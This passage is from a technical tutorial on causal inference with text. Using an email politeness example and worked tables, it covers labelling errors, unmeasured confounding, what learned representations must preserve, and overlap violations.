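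Suppose a company randomly assigns each of 400 customers to write a polite or a curt email about a problem. Half of the problems in each group are simple and half are complicated. Politeness raises the reply rate from 60% to 70% for simple problems and from 20% to 30% for complicated ones. Emails about complicated problems are always long. Curt emails about simple problems are always short, but half of the polite ones are long because of the added courtesies. Length itself has no effect on replies.

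| Length | Polite emails | Answered | Curt emails | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 150 | 65 (43%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Short | 50 | 35 (70%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| All | 200 | 100 (50%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |

The raw difference of 0.10 is correct, but comparing emails of the same length gives differences of 0.23 for long emails and 0.10 for short ones, an average of 0.18. The comparison among long emails is unfair because all the long curt emails concern complicated problems, while a third of the long polite ones concern simple problems.

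A learned summary of these emails would probably include their length, because length predicts replies well. The desk answered 34% of the long emails and 63% of the short ones. Training a summary to predict replies doesn't separate confounders from consequences of politeness. Fong and Grimmer recommend adjusting only for topics that are not functions of the treatment feature, but Imai and Nakamura object that any topic in a fitted model may be mixed up with that feature.

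Imai and Nakamura propose a more direct check. A person or a language model alters only the treatment feature in each text, new readers respond to the altered texts, and the researcher compares the new estimate with the original. If separability holds, the two estimates should be close. But the check requires a second round of data collection, and a careless rewrite could make a sound estimate look wrong.

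### Features that never vary alone

Some features cannot change alone even in principle. A topic model, for instance, describes each text by the share it gives to each topic. The shares sum to one, so raising the share about taxes must lower at least one other. One might object that many features of language are linked in this way, and that estimating the effect of changing one alone therefore means considering texts that nobody could write.

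Wibisono and Wang's approach offers a partial reply, because it only reweights texts that people actually wrote. Ideally, they would hold fixed every property other than the feature, but a search over many features would then need a different list of properties for each one. They use a shared remainder $R$ instead, typically the text's content. Write $U_f$ for the other properties that should stay fixed but are missing from $R$, such as length. Leaving background variables out of the notation, as before, their balance condition is

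$$E[f(A) \mid R, U_f] = E[f(A) \mid R],$$

where $A$ is the text and $f(A)$ its score for the feature. Among texts with the same content, learning that a randomly chosen rater called one of them polite must give no information about its length or any other property in $U_f$.

Suppose the three billing emails with politeness scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are 200, 120 and 40 words long. Shifting towards politeness gives an average length of 163 words, and shifting away gives 77. The estimated effect of 0.11 is then the effect of making emails both politer and about 85 words longer on average.

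Wibisono and Wang point out that this number still has a causal meaning. Given consistency and no unmeasured confounding for whole texts, it is the effect of moving from one realistic mix of texts to another, where other features change along with politeness. That is useful to a company whose customers would write longer emails if it asked them to be polite. It is less useful to someone editing an email with a strict word limit, and researchers should not report it as the effect of politeness alone. They can identify some of the other changes by comparing average length, and any other easily measured property, between the two weighted populations.

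### Errors in measuring the feature

The feature that a codebook records may differ from the one that readers notice. Neubrander and colleagues assume that the two match, which is reasonable when the feature is the presence of particular words. Imai and Nakamura's main analysis fails if two people infer different values of the feature from the same text. Fong and Grimmer allow such disagreement. They treat the feature as present or absent in the text whether or not a reader perceives it, so disagreement changes the interpretation of the effect but not the coding.

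For data that contain only a label from a classifier or word list, Pryzant and colleagues derive how much errors in the label shrink the estimated effect of the perceived feature. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the share of texts labelled polite that readers perceive as curt, and $\varepsilon_1$ the share labelled curt that they perceive as polite, both among texts with the same remaining features $\tilde Z$. If $\delta(\tilde Z)$ is the true effect for those texts, an analysis that uses the labels and adjusts for $\tilde Z$ gives

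$$\psi^{\text{proxy}} = E\big[(1-\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_1)\,\delta(\tilde Z)\big].$$

The shrinkage can be severe for a rare feature. Suppose 140 of 2,000 biographies mention military service, about the same proportion as in the candidate study, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the texts in each group. It flags 133 of the 140 but also 93 of the others, so 41% of the biographies it flags don't mention military service, and an effect of 10 points would be estimated as 5.8 points.

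The estimate can have the wrong sign if a feature helps in some texts and hurts in others, and $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1$ differs between them. If politeness adds 0.20 on billing emails and subtracts 0.10 on technical ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the true average effect is 0.05. If $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1$ is 0.6 for billing emails and zero for technical ones, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = −0.01.

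Pryzant and colleagues tested how labels affect the estimates, using Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks as the outcome and true effects of 8 to 19 percentage points. With word-list labels and adjustment only for the type of product, the estimates were off by 4.4 points on average. Their full method trained a classifier on the word-list labels to find positive reviews that the list had missed, then adjusted for the text. This reduced the average error to 0.4 points, and neither step did nearly as well alone. All the methods got worse quickly when fewer than 80% of the labels were correct. In a deliberately difficult case with a true effect of −15 points, the word list gave +6.3 and the full method gave +0.5. The full method's estimate avoids a large effect of the wrong sign but would lead most people to conclude that there was no effect.

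Labels also had a large effect on the estimates in their analysis of real complaints to a financial regulator. When they adjusted only for the product and company, politeness appeared to make a timely response 4.0 points more likely. This estimate rose to 6.3 points when they also adjusted for the text, and to 9.6 when they instead relabelled the complaints without adjusting for the text. The true effect is unknown, so the larger estimates aren't necessarily better.

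The formula also applies to labels from a language model, provided that the model sees only the text and the analysis adjusts for everything else in the text that affects the outcome. Random labeling mistakes then shrink the estimate. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous when that adjustment is incomplete. Suppose tone has no effect on replies, correct spelling raises the probability of a reply by 0.20, and half of the emails are well spelled. Suppose also that the model labels 70% of the well-spelled emails and 30% of the others polite, whatever their tone. Politeness would then appear to have an effect of 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, which adjusting for spelling would remove.

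Showing the model the whole exchange, including the agent's reply, is worse still, because the label could then depend on the outcome. A model that labels the same text differently on different runs also isn't a fixed codebook, though averaging many runs would give a score of the kind Wibisono and Wang use. If a researcher asks a model to write a biography with military experience, the prompt is only a label for the resulting text. Imai and Nakamura note that people may have to read the texts unless the researcher is willing to assume that the model followed its instructions. An analyst can estimate $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ by checking a random sample by hand. If they are the same for all kinds of text, dividing the estimated effect by $1-\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_1$ undoes the shrinkage.

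Researchers can sometimes ask readers what they perceived, but perceptions depend on the reader. For example, veterans may be more likely to notice a candidate's military service and also more likely to give high ratings to any candidate photographed with a flag. Comparing readers who noticed the service with readers who did not would then mix the effect of noticing it with differences between the readers.

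Imai and Nakamura solve this by using the actual feature $T$ as an instrument for the perceived feature $\tilde T$, which means using only the variation in perception that the text itself causes. With adjustment for the remaining features, the effect of perception is

$$\beta = \frac{E_Z\big[E(Y \mid T=1,Z) - E(Y \mid T=0,Z)\big]}{E_Z\big[E(\tilde T \mid T=1,Z) - E(\tilde T \mid T=0,Z)\big]}.$$

In the earlier example of agents who misread some emails, dividing 0.10 by (0.9 − 0.1) recovers the 0.125 effect of perceived politeness. This is the average effect for agents who perceive politeness only when it is there, and the effect may differ for agents who always or never perceive it.

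The calculation requires monotonicity: the feature's presence never makes a reader less likely to perceive it. This is plausible for military service but less so for politeness, since an elaborate apology can strike some people as sarcastic. It is safer to ask readers about military service after they give their rating, because asking beforehand draws attention to it. Finally, the feature must affect the outcome only through perception. If some readers respond more favorably to a veteran without consciously noticing the service, the formula attributes their response to the readers who did notice, and the estimate is too large.

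## No unmeasured confounding, and what a representation must preserve

Measuring politeness correctly does not make polite and curt emails comparable. The polite ones may get more replies because of who sent them or what they ask for. To rule this out, an analyst assumes no unmeasured confounding: for both values of $t$,

$$Y(t) \perp T \mid Z,$$

where $Z$ contains everything the analyst adjusts for, inside the text or outside it. Among emails with the same $Z$, an email's tone must say nothing about how it would have fared if polite, or how it would have fared if curt. Tone can still be related to the reply the email actually got, and it will be if politeness has an effect.

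Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, show where the assumption enters the adjustment formula:

$$E[Y(t)] = E_Z\big[E[Y(t)\mid Z]\big] = E_Z\big[E[Y(t)\mid T=t,Z]\big] = E_Z\big[E[Y\mid T=t,Z]\big].$$

The first step only splits the average into groups with the same $Z$. The second uses the emails with tone $t$ to represent their whole group, which is valid only if there is no unmeasured confounding. The third uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the recorded one. Overlap ensures that each group has emails of both tones.

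### Confounders outside the text and inside it

A confounder can lie outside the text, in its author, audience or timing. Suppose politeness has no effect, but some customers have a priority contract. The agents can see who has one, but the emails never mention it. On both topics, priority customers send two thirds of the polite emails and one third of the curt ones. The desk answers 90% of priority customers' billing emails and 60% of other customers'. For technical emails, the rates are 50% and 20%.

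The reply rate for polite billing emails is then 2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.80, and for curt ones it is 1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.40 for polite technical emails and 0.30 for curt ones. These are the rates in the first table of emails, where politeness seemed to add 0.10 on each topic.

Feder and colleagues describe a similar problem on a forum where each post shows a male or female icon. If the icon is male by default and only experienced users change it, and experienced users also write more popular posts, the female icon will appear to attract likes.

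Now suppose the company removes the account details and gives each email to a randomly chosen reader, who decides whether to answer it. Contracts can no longer affect the decision. But if readers favour billing questions as strongly as the agents did, topic still adds 0.24 to the raw difference. As with the candidates' biographies, random assignment does not remove confounding within the text.

Removing the account details mattered as much as the random assignment. Randomization breaks any link between the text and its reader, but if the author's name or contract status appears beside the email, every reader assigned that email sees it too, so randomization can't separate its effect from the text's.

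### When the text contains every common cause

Gui and Veitch argue that because the treatment is a linguistic property, it is often reasonable to assume the text has information about all common causes of treatment and outcome. The text determines the treatment, but the analyst must also assume that the factors outside the text that affect the reply are unrelated to tone once the text's other relevant features are fixed.

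Labels from randomly assigned annotators who see only the text satisfy this requirement. Lin and colleagues note that several prominent language datasets, including the sentiment dataset SST, were labeled this way. Some annotators may be harsher than others, but random assignment means a harsh annotator is no more likely than a lenient one to get a polite text.

The requirement is much less plausible for ordinary records. Forum readers may recognize an author and upvote anything that person writes. A product's price affects its sales and may also affect how harshly people review it, yet many reviews never mention the price. If the company recorded prices, the analyst can add them to $Z$. The product's category is easier to adjust for because the review usually reveals it.

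When the treatment is not in the text, researchers make a related assumption, that the text can measure the hidden confounders. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, identifies this as the major assumption in such studies. One of its examples is a person's occupation, which may be missing from a dataset but inferable from text. Another is censorship, where the content of a post can influence both whether censors remove it and how often its author posts afterwards. The assumption seems safer for censorship, because the censors read the post itself, whereas a person's writing may not reveal their occupation.

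*Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* tests what happens when the text reveals only part of a confounder. The simulated confounder combines a component that a language model can infer from the text with random noise that it can't. The estimates got worse as the noise's share grew, but they were always better than the unadjusted estimate. Partial adjustment helped because both components biased the estimate in the same direction. When biases have opposite signs, removing only one can make the estimate worse. Suppose politeness has a true effect of 0.10, topic biases the comparison by +0.24, and hidden contracts bias it by −0.20. The raw difference is 0.14, but adjusting for topic alone gives −0.10.

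### What a summary of the text must keep

Even if the text contains every confounder, the analyst has to replace it with a shorter representation $B=b(X)$, which may lose some of them. Neubrander and colleagues require the representation to satisfy

$$E[Y(t)\mid Z,B]=E[Y(t)\mid B],$$

where $Z$ now means the true confounders in the text. Once we know $B$, learning the topic must not improve our prediction of either potential outcome. If tone also tells us nothing more about the average potential outcomes given $Z$ and $B$, then

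$$E[Y\mid T=t,B]=E\big[E[Y(t)\mid Z,B]\,\big|\,T=t,B\big]=E[Y(t)\mid B],$$

so comparing emails with the same $B$ gives the right answer, provided there is overlap.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Suppose that 80% of refund requests and 80% of password questions are polite, but the desk answers refund requests far more often. The propensity score is 0.8 for both, so a representation consisting only of that score does not distinguish them, and the condition fails. Adjusting for the score still works, because the polite and curt emails with a score of 0.8 contain the same mix of refund requests and password questions.

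*Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* proves that if adjusting for all the words is enough to remove confounding, so is adjusting for a representation that preserves either the propensity score or the expected outcomes with and without the treatment. A representation can keep even less, dropping information about the outcome that is irrelevant to the treatment, or information about the treatment that is irrelevant to the outcome. The paper calls representations that keep enough "causally sufficient embeddings".

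Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, give an exact formula for the bias when a representation keeps too little. Assuming that $X$ contains all the confounders, the error in the average effect on the treated is

$$\tau_B-\tau=E_0\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(m_0(X),\,r(X)\,\big|\,B\big)\Big],\qquad r(x)=\frac{p(x\mid T=1)}{p(x\mid T=0)}.$$

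Here $m_0(X)$ is the expected outcome without the treatment, and the subscript 0 means that the averages cover only untreated units, such as the curt emails. The estimate is biased if, among curt emails with the same representation, the ones that resemble polite emails also get more replies. A representation can therefore lose a feature that predicts only tone or only replies without biasing the estimate, but losing topic can bias it because topic predicts both.

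### A representation that blurs topic

Suppose a representation of the emails in the first table keeps only one bit, "billing" or "technical", which gives the correct topic for 80% of the emails in each combination of topic and tone. As in the original example, politeness adds 0.10 and topic is the only confounder.

| Representation | Polite emails | Answered | Curt emails | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
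| "Billing" | 340 | 264 (77.6%) | 160 | 80 (50.0%) |
| "Technical" | 160 | 96 (60.0%) | 340 | 110 (32.4%) |

Politeness now appears to add 0.276 in both rows, so the bias is 0.176. The comparison in the "billing" row is unfair because 320 of its 340 polite emails are actually about billing, compared with 80 of its 160 curt ones.

Clivio and colleagues' formula gives the same number. Billing emails make up 80% of the polite group and 20% of the curt group, so $r$ is 4 for billing emails and 0.25 for technical ones. The values of $m_0$ are 0.70 for billing and 0.30 for technical. Half of the curt emails in the "billing" row concern billing, so the covariance of $r$ and $m_0$ there is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3.75 × 0.40 = 0.375. In the "technical" row, 20 of the 340 curt emails concern billing, and the covariance is 0.083. Weighting each covariance by its row's share of the curt emails gives 0.32 × 0.375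 + 0.68 × 0.083 = 0.176.

| Emails whose topic the representation gets right | Estimated effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0.340 | 0.240 |
| 80% | 0.276 | 0.176 |
| 90% | 0.212 | 0.112 |
| 95% | 0.164 | 0.064 |
| 99% | 0.115 | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0 |

A representation from which we can recover the topic of 90% of the emails still leaves almost half of the original bias.

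### Training a representation to keep confounders

One way to keep the confounders is to train the representation on the two things they predict. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* does this with BERT, a language model that turns a text into vectors. For a document with embedding $\lambda$, training minimizes

$$\big(Y-\hat Q(T,\lambda)\big)^2+\text{CrossEntropy}\big(T,\hat g(\lambda)\big)+L_{\text{words}},$$

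where $\hat Q$ predicts the outcome, $\hat g$ predicts the treatment, and $L_{\text{words}}$ penalizes the model for failing to guess words hidden from it. The reason for the last term is that readers respond to what a text means, so features that help with understanding language should also be the ones that confound.

The tests used real Reddit comments with simulated scores, a true effect of 1.00, and the comment's forum as the confounder. Without adjustment, the estimate was 1.24. Adjusting for the trained embeddings gave 1.07 or 1.15, depending on the estimator, while adjusting for BERT's embeddings without this training gave −15.0 or −14.1. The models that predicted outcomes from the untrained embeddings may have failed, so these last two estimates don't prove that the embeddings had lost information about the forum.

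Under much stronger confounding, adjusting with the trained embeddings reduced the estimate from 3.48 to 1.14 or 0.94. But with weak confounding and noisy scores, the unadjusted estimate was 0.99 and the trained embeddings gave 1.50 or 2.07, so adjustment can add more error than it removes when there is little confounding.

The paper also studies 11,778 real computer science papers. Those containing the word "Theorem" had an acceptance rate 0.21 higher than the rest, and adjusting for the abstract reduced this difference to 0.16 or 0.18. Adjustment also changed the apparent benefit of a fashionable title word, such as "neural", from 0.08 to a small negative effect. But reviewers read much more than the abstract, so the abstract could easily omit a confounder such as the quality of the experiments.

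The treatment in this study was not a feature of the text that BERT read. When the treatment is a feature of the text, such as the tone of an email, training a representation to predict it from that text can destroy overlap.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check whether an embedding has kept the relevant information, and they recommend using the best language model available. This is sensible, but good general performance is weak evidence that the embedding has kept any particular confounder, especially when losing 10% of it can leave half of the bias.

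### Balanced representations

Another approach makes the treated and untreated groups look alike. The motivation is that an outcome model trained on curt emails sees few billing questions, so its predictions for them may be poor. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, train a network to predict outcomes from a representation $\Phi$ while penalizing the distance between the distributions of $\Phi$ in the two groups. They prove that

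$$\epsilon_{\text{PEHE}}\le 2\Big(\epsilon_F^{t=0}+\epsilon_F^{t=1}+B_\Phi\,\text{IPM}\big(p_\Phi^{t=1},p_\Phi^{t=0}\big)-2\sigma_Y^2\Big).$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the estimated effect for each kind of unit. The $\epsilon_F$ terms are the errors in predicting recorded outcomes, IPM is the distance between the groups, $B_\Phi$ is a constant that depends on the representation, and $\sigma_Y^2$ reflects variation in outcomes that no model could predict. The distance is zero in a randomized experiment.

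The proof assumes that $\Phi$ is one-to-one, so different inputs have different representations and no information is lost. If a network can discard information, it can lower the penalty by discarding whatever distinguishes the groups, including the confounders. In the email example, the easiest way to make the representations of polite and curt emails similar is to discard the topic.

The extreme case shows how badly this can go. If $\Phi$ has exactly the same distribution in both groups, then

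$$E_\Phi\big[E[Y\mid T=1,\Phi]-E[Y\mid T=0,\Phi]\big]=E[Y\mid T=1]-E[Y\mid T=0],$$

because averaging over all the emails gives each value of $\Phi$ the weight it already had within each group. Adjusting for a perfectly balanced representation therefore returns the raw difference, 0.34 for the emails. For a one-to-one $\Phi$, perfect balance is impossible unless the groups were already alike. Such a network can still reduce the distance by shrinking the whole representation, but with a distance measure such as the Wasserstein metric, $B_\Phi$ grows to compensate.

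Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, point out that most implementations don't enforce the one-to-one condition. They call the error that results from losing confounders "representation-induced confounding bias". A representation can lose confounders because it has too few dimensions or because the balancing penalty is too strong. They distinguish this bias from a loss of heterogeneity, which occurs when a representation loses a feature that changes the size of the effect but is unrelated to treatment. The estimates are then still correct averages for coarser groups, whereas losing a confounder can make even the averages wrong.

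In their experiments, balancing helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. On a benchmark based on a programme for infants, with 25 background variables, a network without balancing chose the wrong treatment for 3.2% of cases, and strong balancing reduced this to 2.0%. On a benchmark made from images of handwritten digits, strong balancing raised the error rate from 11% to 32%. In later work, *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025) find that balancing also requires the potential outcomes or effects to vary little where overlap is poor, which the absence of unmeasured confounding does not guarantee.

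### Bounds on the bias from compression

When the original variables are available, an analyst can measure how much information about treatment the representation has lost. Melnychuk and colleagues compare the odds of treatment given the original variables $x$ with the odds given the representation $\phi$, and find the smallest $\Gamma(\phi)\ge 1$ such that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma(\phi)}\le\frac{e(x)/(1-e(x))}{e(\phi)/(1-e(\phi))}\le\Gamma(\phi)$$

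for every $x$ with that representation. They then work out how high and how low the effect could be if the lost information were as misleading as $\Gamma$ allows. A value of 1 means that the representation has kept everything relevant to treatment, and so has introduced no confounding.

For the representation that gets 80% of topics right, the odds that a technical email marked "billing" is polite are 1 to 4, or 0.25, while the odds for the whole "billing" row are 340 to 160, or 2.125. The ratio is 8.5, which is $\Gamma$ for that row and, by symmetry, for the other. The resulting bounds on the average effect, −0.26 and 0.62, contain the true value of 0.10 but don't determine its sign.

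A better representation doesn't necessarily give tighter bounds. If the representation gets 99% of topics right, the bias falls to 0.015, but $\Gamma$ rises to 15.4 and the bounds widen slightly, to between −0.30 and 0.63. This is because $\Gamma$ depends on the worst mismatch in each row, however rare. The bounds also widen when a representation drops a feature that predicts only treatment, even though dropping it is harmless.

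Melnychuk and colleagues use the bounds to decide when to withhold a recommendation. In a simulation that compressed two variables into one number, a standard network's treatment recommendations were wrong in 31% of cases. Withholding recommendations wherever the bounds included zero lowered the error rate to 18% among those that remained. In a few settings, using the bounds made decisions worse, and in one handwriting test the error rate rose from 16% to 35%.

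The method is harder to use when the treatment is a feature of the text, because the propensity given the full text is 0 or 1, which makes $\Gamma$ infinite. The email calculation avoids this only because it treats the true topic, rather than the whole email, as the original variable.

### Representations from pretrained models

Training a representation for each study takes a lot of data, so many researchers would rather use one from an existing model. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, examine when this works. The minimum requirement for estimating the ATE, which they call validity, is that adjusting for the representation gives the same average outcomes as adjusting for the full text or image:

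$$E\big[E[Y\mid T=t,B]\big]=E\big[E[Y\mid T=t,X]\big].$$

Their main theorem concerns double machine learning, which fits models of the outcome and the treatment on one part of the data and combines them in a doubly robust estimate on the rest. If the representation is valid, overlap holds, and neural networks can learn both models fast enough, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples and its confidence intervals are correct. The networks can learn fast enough if the functions they estimate break down into steps that each have few inputs relative to their smoothness. The theorem assumes that the representation is valid and does not prove this for any particular pretrained model.

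Schulte and colleagues also show why standard methods such as lasso regression and random forests do badly with these vectors. Lasso selects a few important coordinates, and random forests split on one coordinate at a time. But a network's next layer can undo any rotation of the representation, so training doesn't favor storing topic in one coordinate over spreading it across hundreds.

They tested the methods on 50,000 film reviews, each represented by 768 numbers from BERT. They simulated the treatment and outcome, with the review's sentiment as the confounder. Double machine learning gave unbiased estimates with ordinary linear models but clearly biased ones with lasso or random forests. In a similar test on 500 chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the confounder, a pretrained network removed the bias but networks trained from scratch did not. Such models are known to detect sentiment and pneumonia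 well, so these experiments mainly test estimation when the representation preserves the confounder.

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, try to make the adjustment easier to inspect. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that rewrites each text's embedding as 128 features, of which at most 32 are active. They then use lasso regression to select features that predict treatment, adding more until a statistical test shows no evidence that the rest would improve the prediction. They adjust for the selected features with double machine learning or by matching, which compares only texts whose features fall into the same ranges.

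They ran 100 simulations in each of several settings, with a true effect of 2. In one setting, the confounder was whether a newsgroup post concerned computers, religion or something else. In another, it was a combination of five labels on 62,007 EU legal documents. The table gives the average bias, the share of confidence intervals that contained the true effect (coverage), and the share of treated texts that were matched.

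| Adjustment | Newsgroups: bias | Coverage | Matched | EU documents: bias | Coverage | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0% | – | 0.286 | 0% | – |
| Topic model, matching | 0.104 | 28% | 2.1% | 0.034 | 59% | 20.9% |
| Embeddings, double machine learning | 0.191 | 0% | – | 0.291 | 0% | – |
| All SAE features, double machine learning | 0.054 | 0% | – | 0.132 | 0% | – |
| All SAE features, matching | 0.021 | 95% | 0.3% | 0.034 | 92% | 0.25% |
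| Selected SAE features, matching | 0.027 | 77% | 4.8% | 0.031 | 91% | 0.42% |

Adjusting for the embeddings gave a worse estimate than not adjusting. The SAE features are computed from the embeddings, so the embeddings contain at least as much confounding information. The problem must be in the estimation, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that their simple models could use the SAE features more easily. A representation can therefore satisfy the sufficiency condition and still give a badly biased estimate.

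The matching results also look better than they might in practice. Matching on SAE features often discarded more than 99% of the treated texts. This caused little bias because the simulated effect was the same for every text, but in real data the effect could be quite different for the few matched texts than for the rest. The method also assumes that the text existed before the treatment. If the treatment were the tone of the same emails, the selection step would probably pick features that encode tone itself.

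### What the data can and cannot check

No test on the company's records can establish that there is no unmeasured confounding. The assumption concerns how curt emails would have fared if they had been polite, which the records don't show. In the priority contracts example, the same table of replies is compatible with an effect of 0.10 and an effect of zero. A million more emails would only make the estimates of the same four reply rates more precise. Shalit and colleagues say that the choice must rest on knowledge of the subject. For the support desk, that means finding out what the agents see on their screens and how they decide which email to open next.

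An analyst can more easily check whether a representation has lost a known confounder. They can label the topics of a few hundred emails by hand and see how well the representation predicts them, or compare how often each topic occurs among polite and curt emails after adjustment. If the topics remain unbalanced, the adjustment has failed, but this comparison can't detect imbalance in confounders that nobody labeled.

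Neubrander and colleagues suggest comparing how well the representation and the true confounders predict treatment. Guesses of an email's tone would be wrong 20% of the time if based on its topic, but 32% if based on the representation that gets 80% of topics right. The higher error indicates that the representation has lost information about the confounder. But the true confounders are usually unknown, and a representation could match their error rate by encoding something that predicts tone but is irrelevant to replies, such as how the writer signs off. A poor classifier could also produce a high error, even with a good representation.

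An analyst using the SAE method can check for two more warning signs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the SAE to 32 features, the procedure selected nearly all of them in the more complex settings, which suggested that the SAE was too small. They also had a language model describe the selected features. In the newsgroup simulations, these features included references to Bible passages and computer hardware, as expected from the confounders built into the simulations. If the features selected for the support emails included nothing about billing, the analyst would have good reason to distrust the adjustment.

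An analyst can check for confounders outside the text by testing for an effect on an outcome that the wording cannot influence. Suppose the company's software acknowledges every email, whatever its wording, but runs slowly at busy times. If polite emails still appear to get faster acknowledgements after adjustment, the adjustment has probably not removed differences in when polite and curt emails arrive. The check would not detect confounding by the priority contracts, because the software handles all customers' emails alike.

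## Overlap: how a rich representation destroys the comparison

Adjusting for topic worked in the first table of emails because the company had received both polite and curt emails on each topic. The propensity score was 0.8 for billing emails and 0.2 for technical ones. Now suppose that every polite email contains the word "please", no curt one does, and the analyst's representation records both the topic and whether this word appears.

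| Group | Polite emails | Curt emails | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, "please" | 400 | 0 | 1 |
| Billing, no "please" | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Technical, "please" | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Technical, no "please" | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The representation still contains topic, the only confounder, but no row has emails both with and without "please". The adjustment formula now requires the reply rate for curt billing emails that contain "please", and there are no such emails.

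Software may return a number anyway. With propensities of exactly 1 and 0, inverse propensity weighting gives every email a weight of 1, so each one represents only itself. Comparing the weighted average reply rates then gives 0.34, the raw difference. Regression has a different problem. For any number $a$, the equation

$$\text{reply rate} = 0.30 + 0.40 \times \text{billing} + a \times \text{polite} + (0.10 - a) \times \text{“please”}$$

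fits all four rows perfectly, so the data can't tell us whether the effect of politeness is 0.10, zero or −3. Gui and Veitch warn that a model given both the text and the treatment may ignore the treatment, which amounts to setting $a=0$. They avoid this by predicting the outcome separately with and without the treatment, but the prediction for a polite email as if it were curt is still an extrapolation.

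### Real and apparent violations

Gui and Veitch call this an apparent violation of overlap. The company received both polite and curt emails about billing, and "please" is part of politeness rather than a confounder. Adjustment requires overlap only given the parts of the text that confound the comparison. If the analyst removes "please" from the representation, the propensities return to 0.8 and 0.2.

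Other violations are real. Suppose customers' servers also send the desk automatic outage alerts, all of them curt. No choice of representation will produce a polite alert to compare them with. *A First Course in Causal Inference* also raises the philosophical problem that if a unit could never have received the treatment, it is unclear what its potential outcome under treatment means. We can easily imagine a polite alert, but the agents' reply to it might depend on whether they thought a person had written it.

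A small sample can appear to violate overlap even when the population doesn't. If 80% of emails on a topic are polite, a random sample of ten will contain only polite emails about 11% of the time.

Whether an overlap violation is real can also depend on which effect the analyst wants to estimate. Suppose customers who write politely about billing always explain which charge looks wrong, and curt ones never do, so the tone can be predicted perfectly from whether an email includes the explanation. If the analyst counts the explanation as part of politeness, polite and curt billing emails can still be compared. But estimating the direct effect of polite wording with the explanation held fixed requires polite and curt billing emails that both include it or both leave it out, and there are none.

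### Propensities close to 0 and 1

A learned representation usually records a word like "please" imperfectly. Suppose it records the word correctly for 99% of the emails, and its errors are unrelated to replies. Among the billing emails that it marks as containing "please", 396 are polite and one is curt. That one curt email represents all 397, so the estimated effect changes by 0.40 depending on whether the desk answered it.

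D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, therefore distinguish two conditions. Population overlap requires only that every propensity lies strictly between 0 and 1. Strict overlap requires a margin $\eta$ such that every propensity lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. The first is enough for identification, but the usual guarantees for flexible estimators need the second. In large samples, the lowest variance such an estimator can achieve is roughly

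$$\frac{1}{n}\,E\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y(1)\mid B)}{e(B)}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y(0)\mid B)}{1-e(B)}+\big(\tau(B)-\tau\big)^2\right],$$

where $B$ is the representation, $e(B)$ the propensity score and $\tau(B)$ the average effect for emails with that representation. The propensities are in the denominators, so a few extreme ones can dominate the total. For the 1,000 emails, the formula gives these standard errors:

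| What the representation keeps | Propensities | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Topic | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Topic and a 99% accurate record of "please" | 0.003 to 0.997 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Topic and "please" | 0 and 1 | undefined | – |

The analyst using the third representation would need about 53 times as many emails to match the precision of the second.

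### The classifier-error bound

Neubrander and colleagues relate overlap to how well a classifier can predict the treatment from the representation. The best possible classifier guesses whichever value of the treatment is more likely, so it is wrong with probability $\min(e(B),\,1-e(B))$. Its average error is

$$R = E\big[\min(e(B),\,1-e(B))\big].$$

For any document whose propensity is between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the probability of error is at least $\alpha$. Even if the classifier made no errors on the other documents, $R$ would therefore be at least $\alpha$ times the share of documents in this range. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives

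$$P\big(\alpha \le e(B) \le 1-\alpha\big) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}.$$

If $R=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, at most 10% of the documents have propensities from 0.1 to 0.9. The share is exactly 10% if those documents all have propensities of 0.1 or 0.9 and the rest have 0 or 1. It can also be zero, as with the 99% accurate record of "please", which gives $R=0.01$ but leaves no emails in the range.

Nobody knows $R$ exactly, but the error of any real classifier on new documents estimates an upper limit on it. An error of 1% on a large held-out sample is therefore strong evidence of poor overlap, while a high error is inconclusive because a better classifier might succeed. Even a large $R$ doesn't guarantee overlap. If half of the documents have a propensity of 0.5 and the other half have propensities of 0 or 1, then $R=0.25$, but the documents in the second half have nothing to compare them with.

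D'Amour and colleagues proved the same inequality for ordinary covariates, to show how much data an analyst might have to discard. Neubrander and colleagues apply it to representations that encode the treatment. In their simulations with topic models, when the representation included the topics defining the treatment, an average of 99.98% of documents fell outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

They also treat any $R$ below $R^*$, the lowest error possible using only the true confounders, as a violation of overlap. This is too strict, because in the email example $R^*$ is 0.2, and a representation with propensities of 0.15 and 0.85 would have a lower error but still adequate overlap. An $R$ far below $R^*$ is more worrying, since the representation must then contain a lot of information about tone that the analyst doesn't need.

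### Many weak clues

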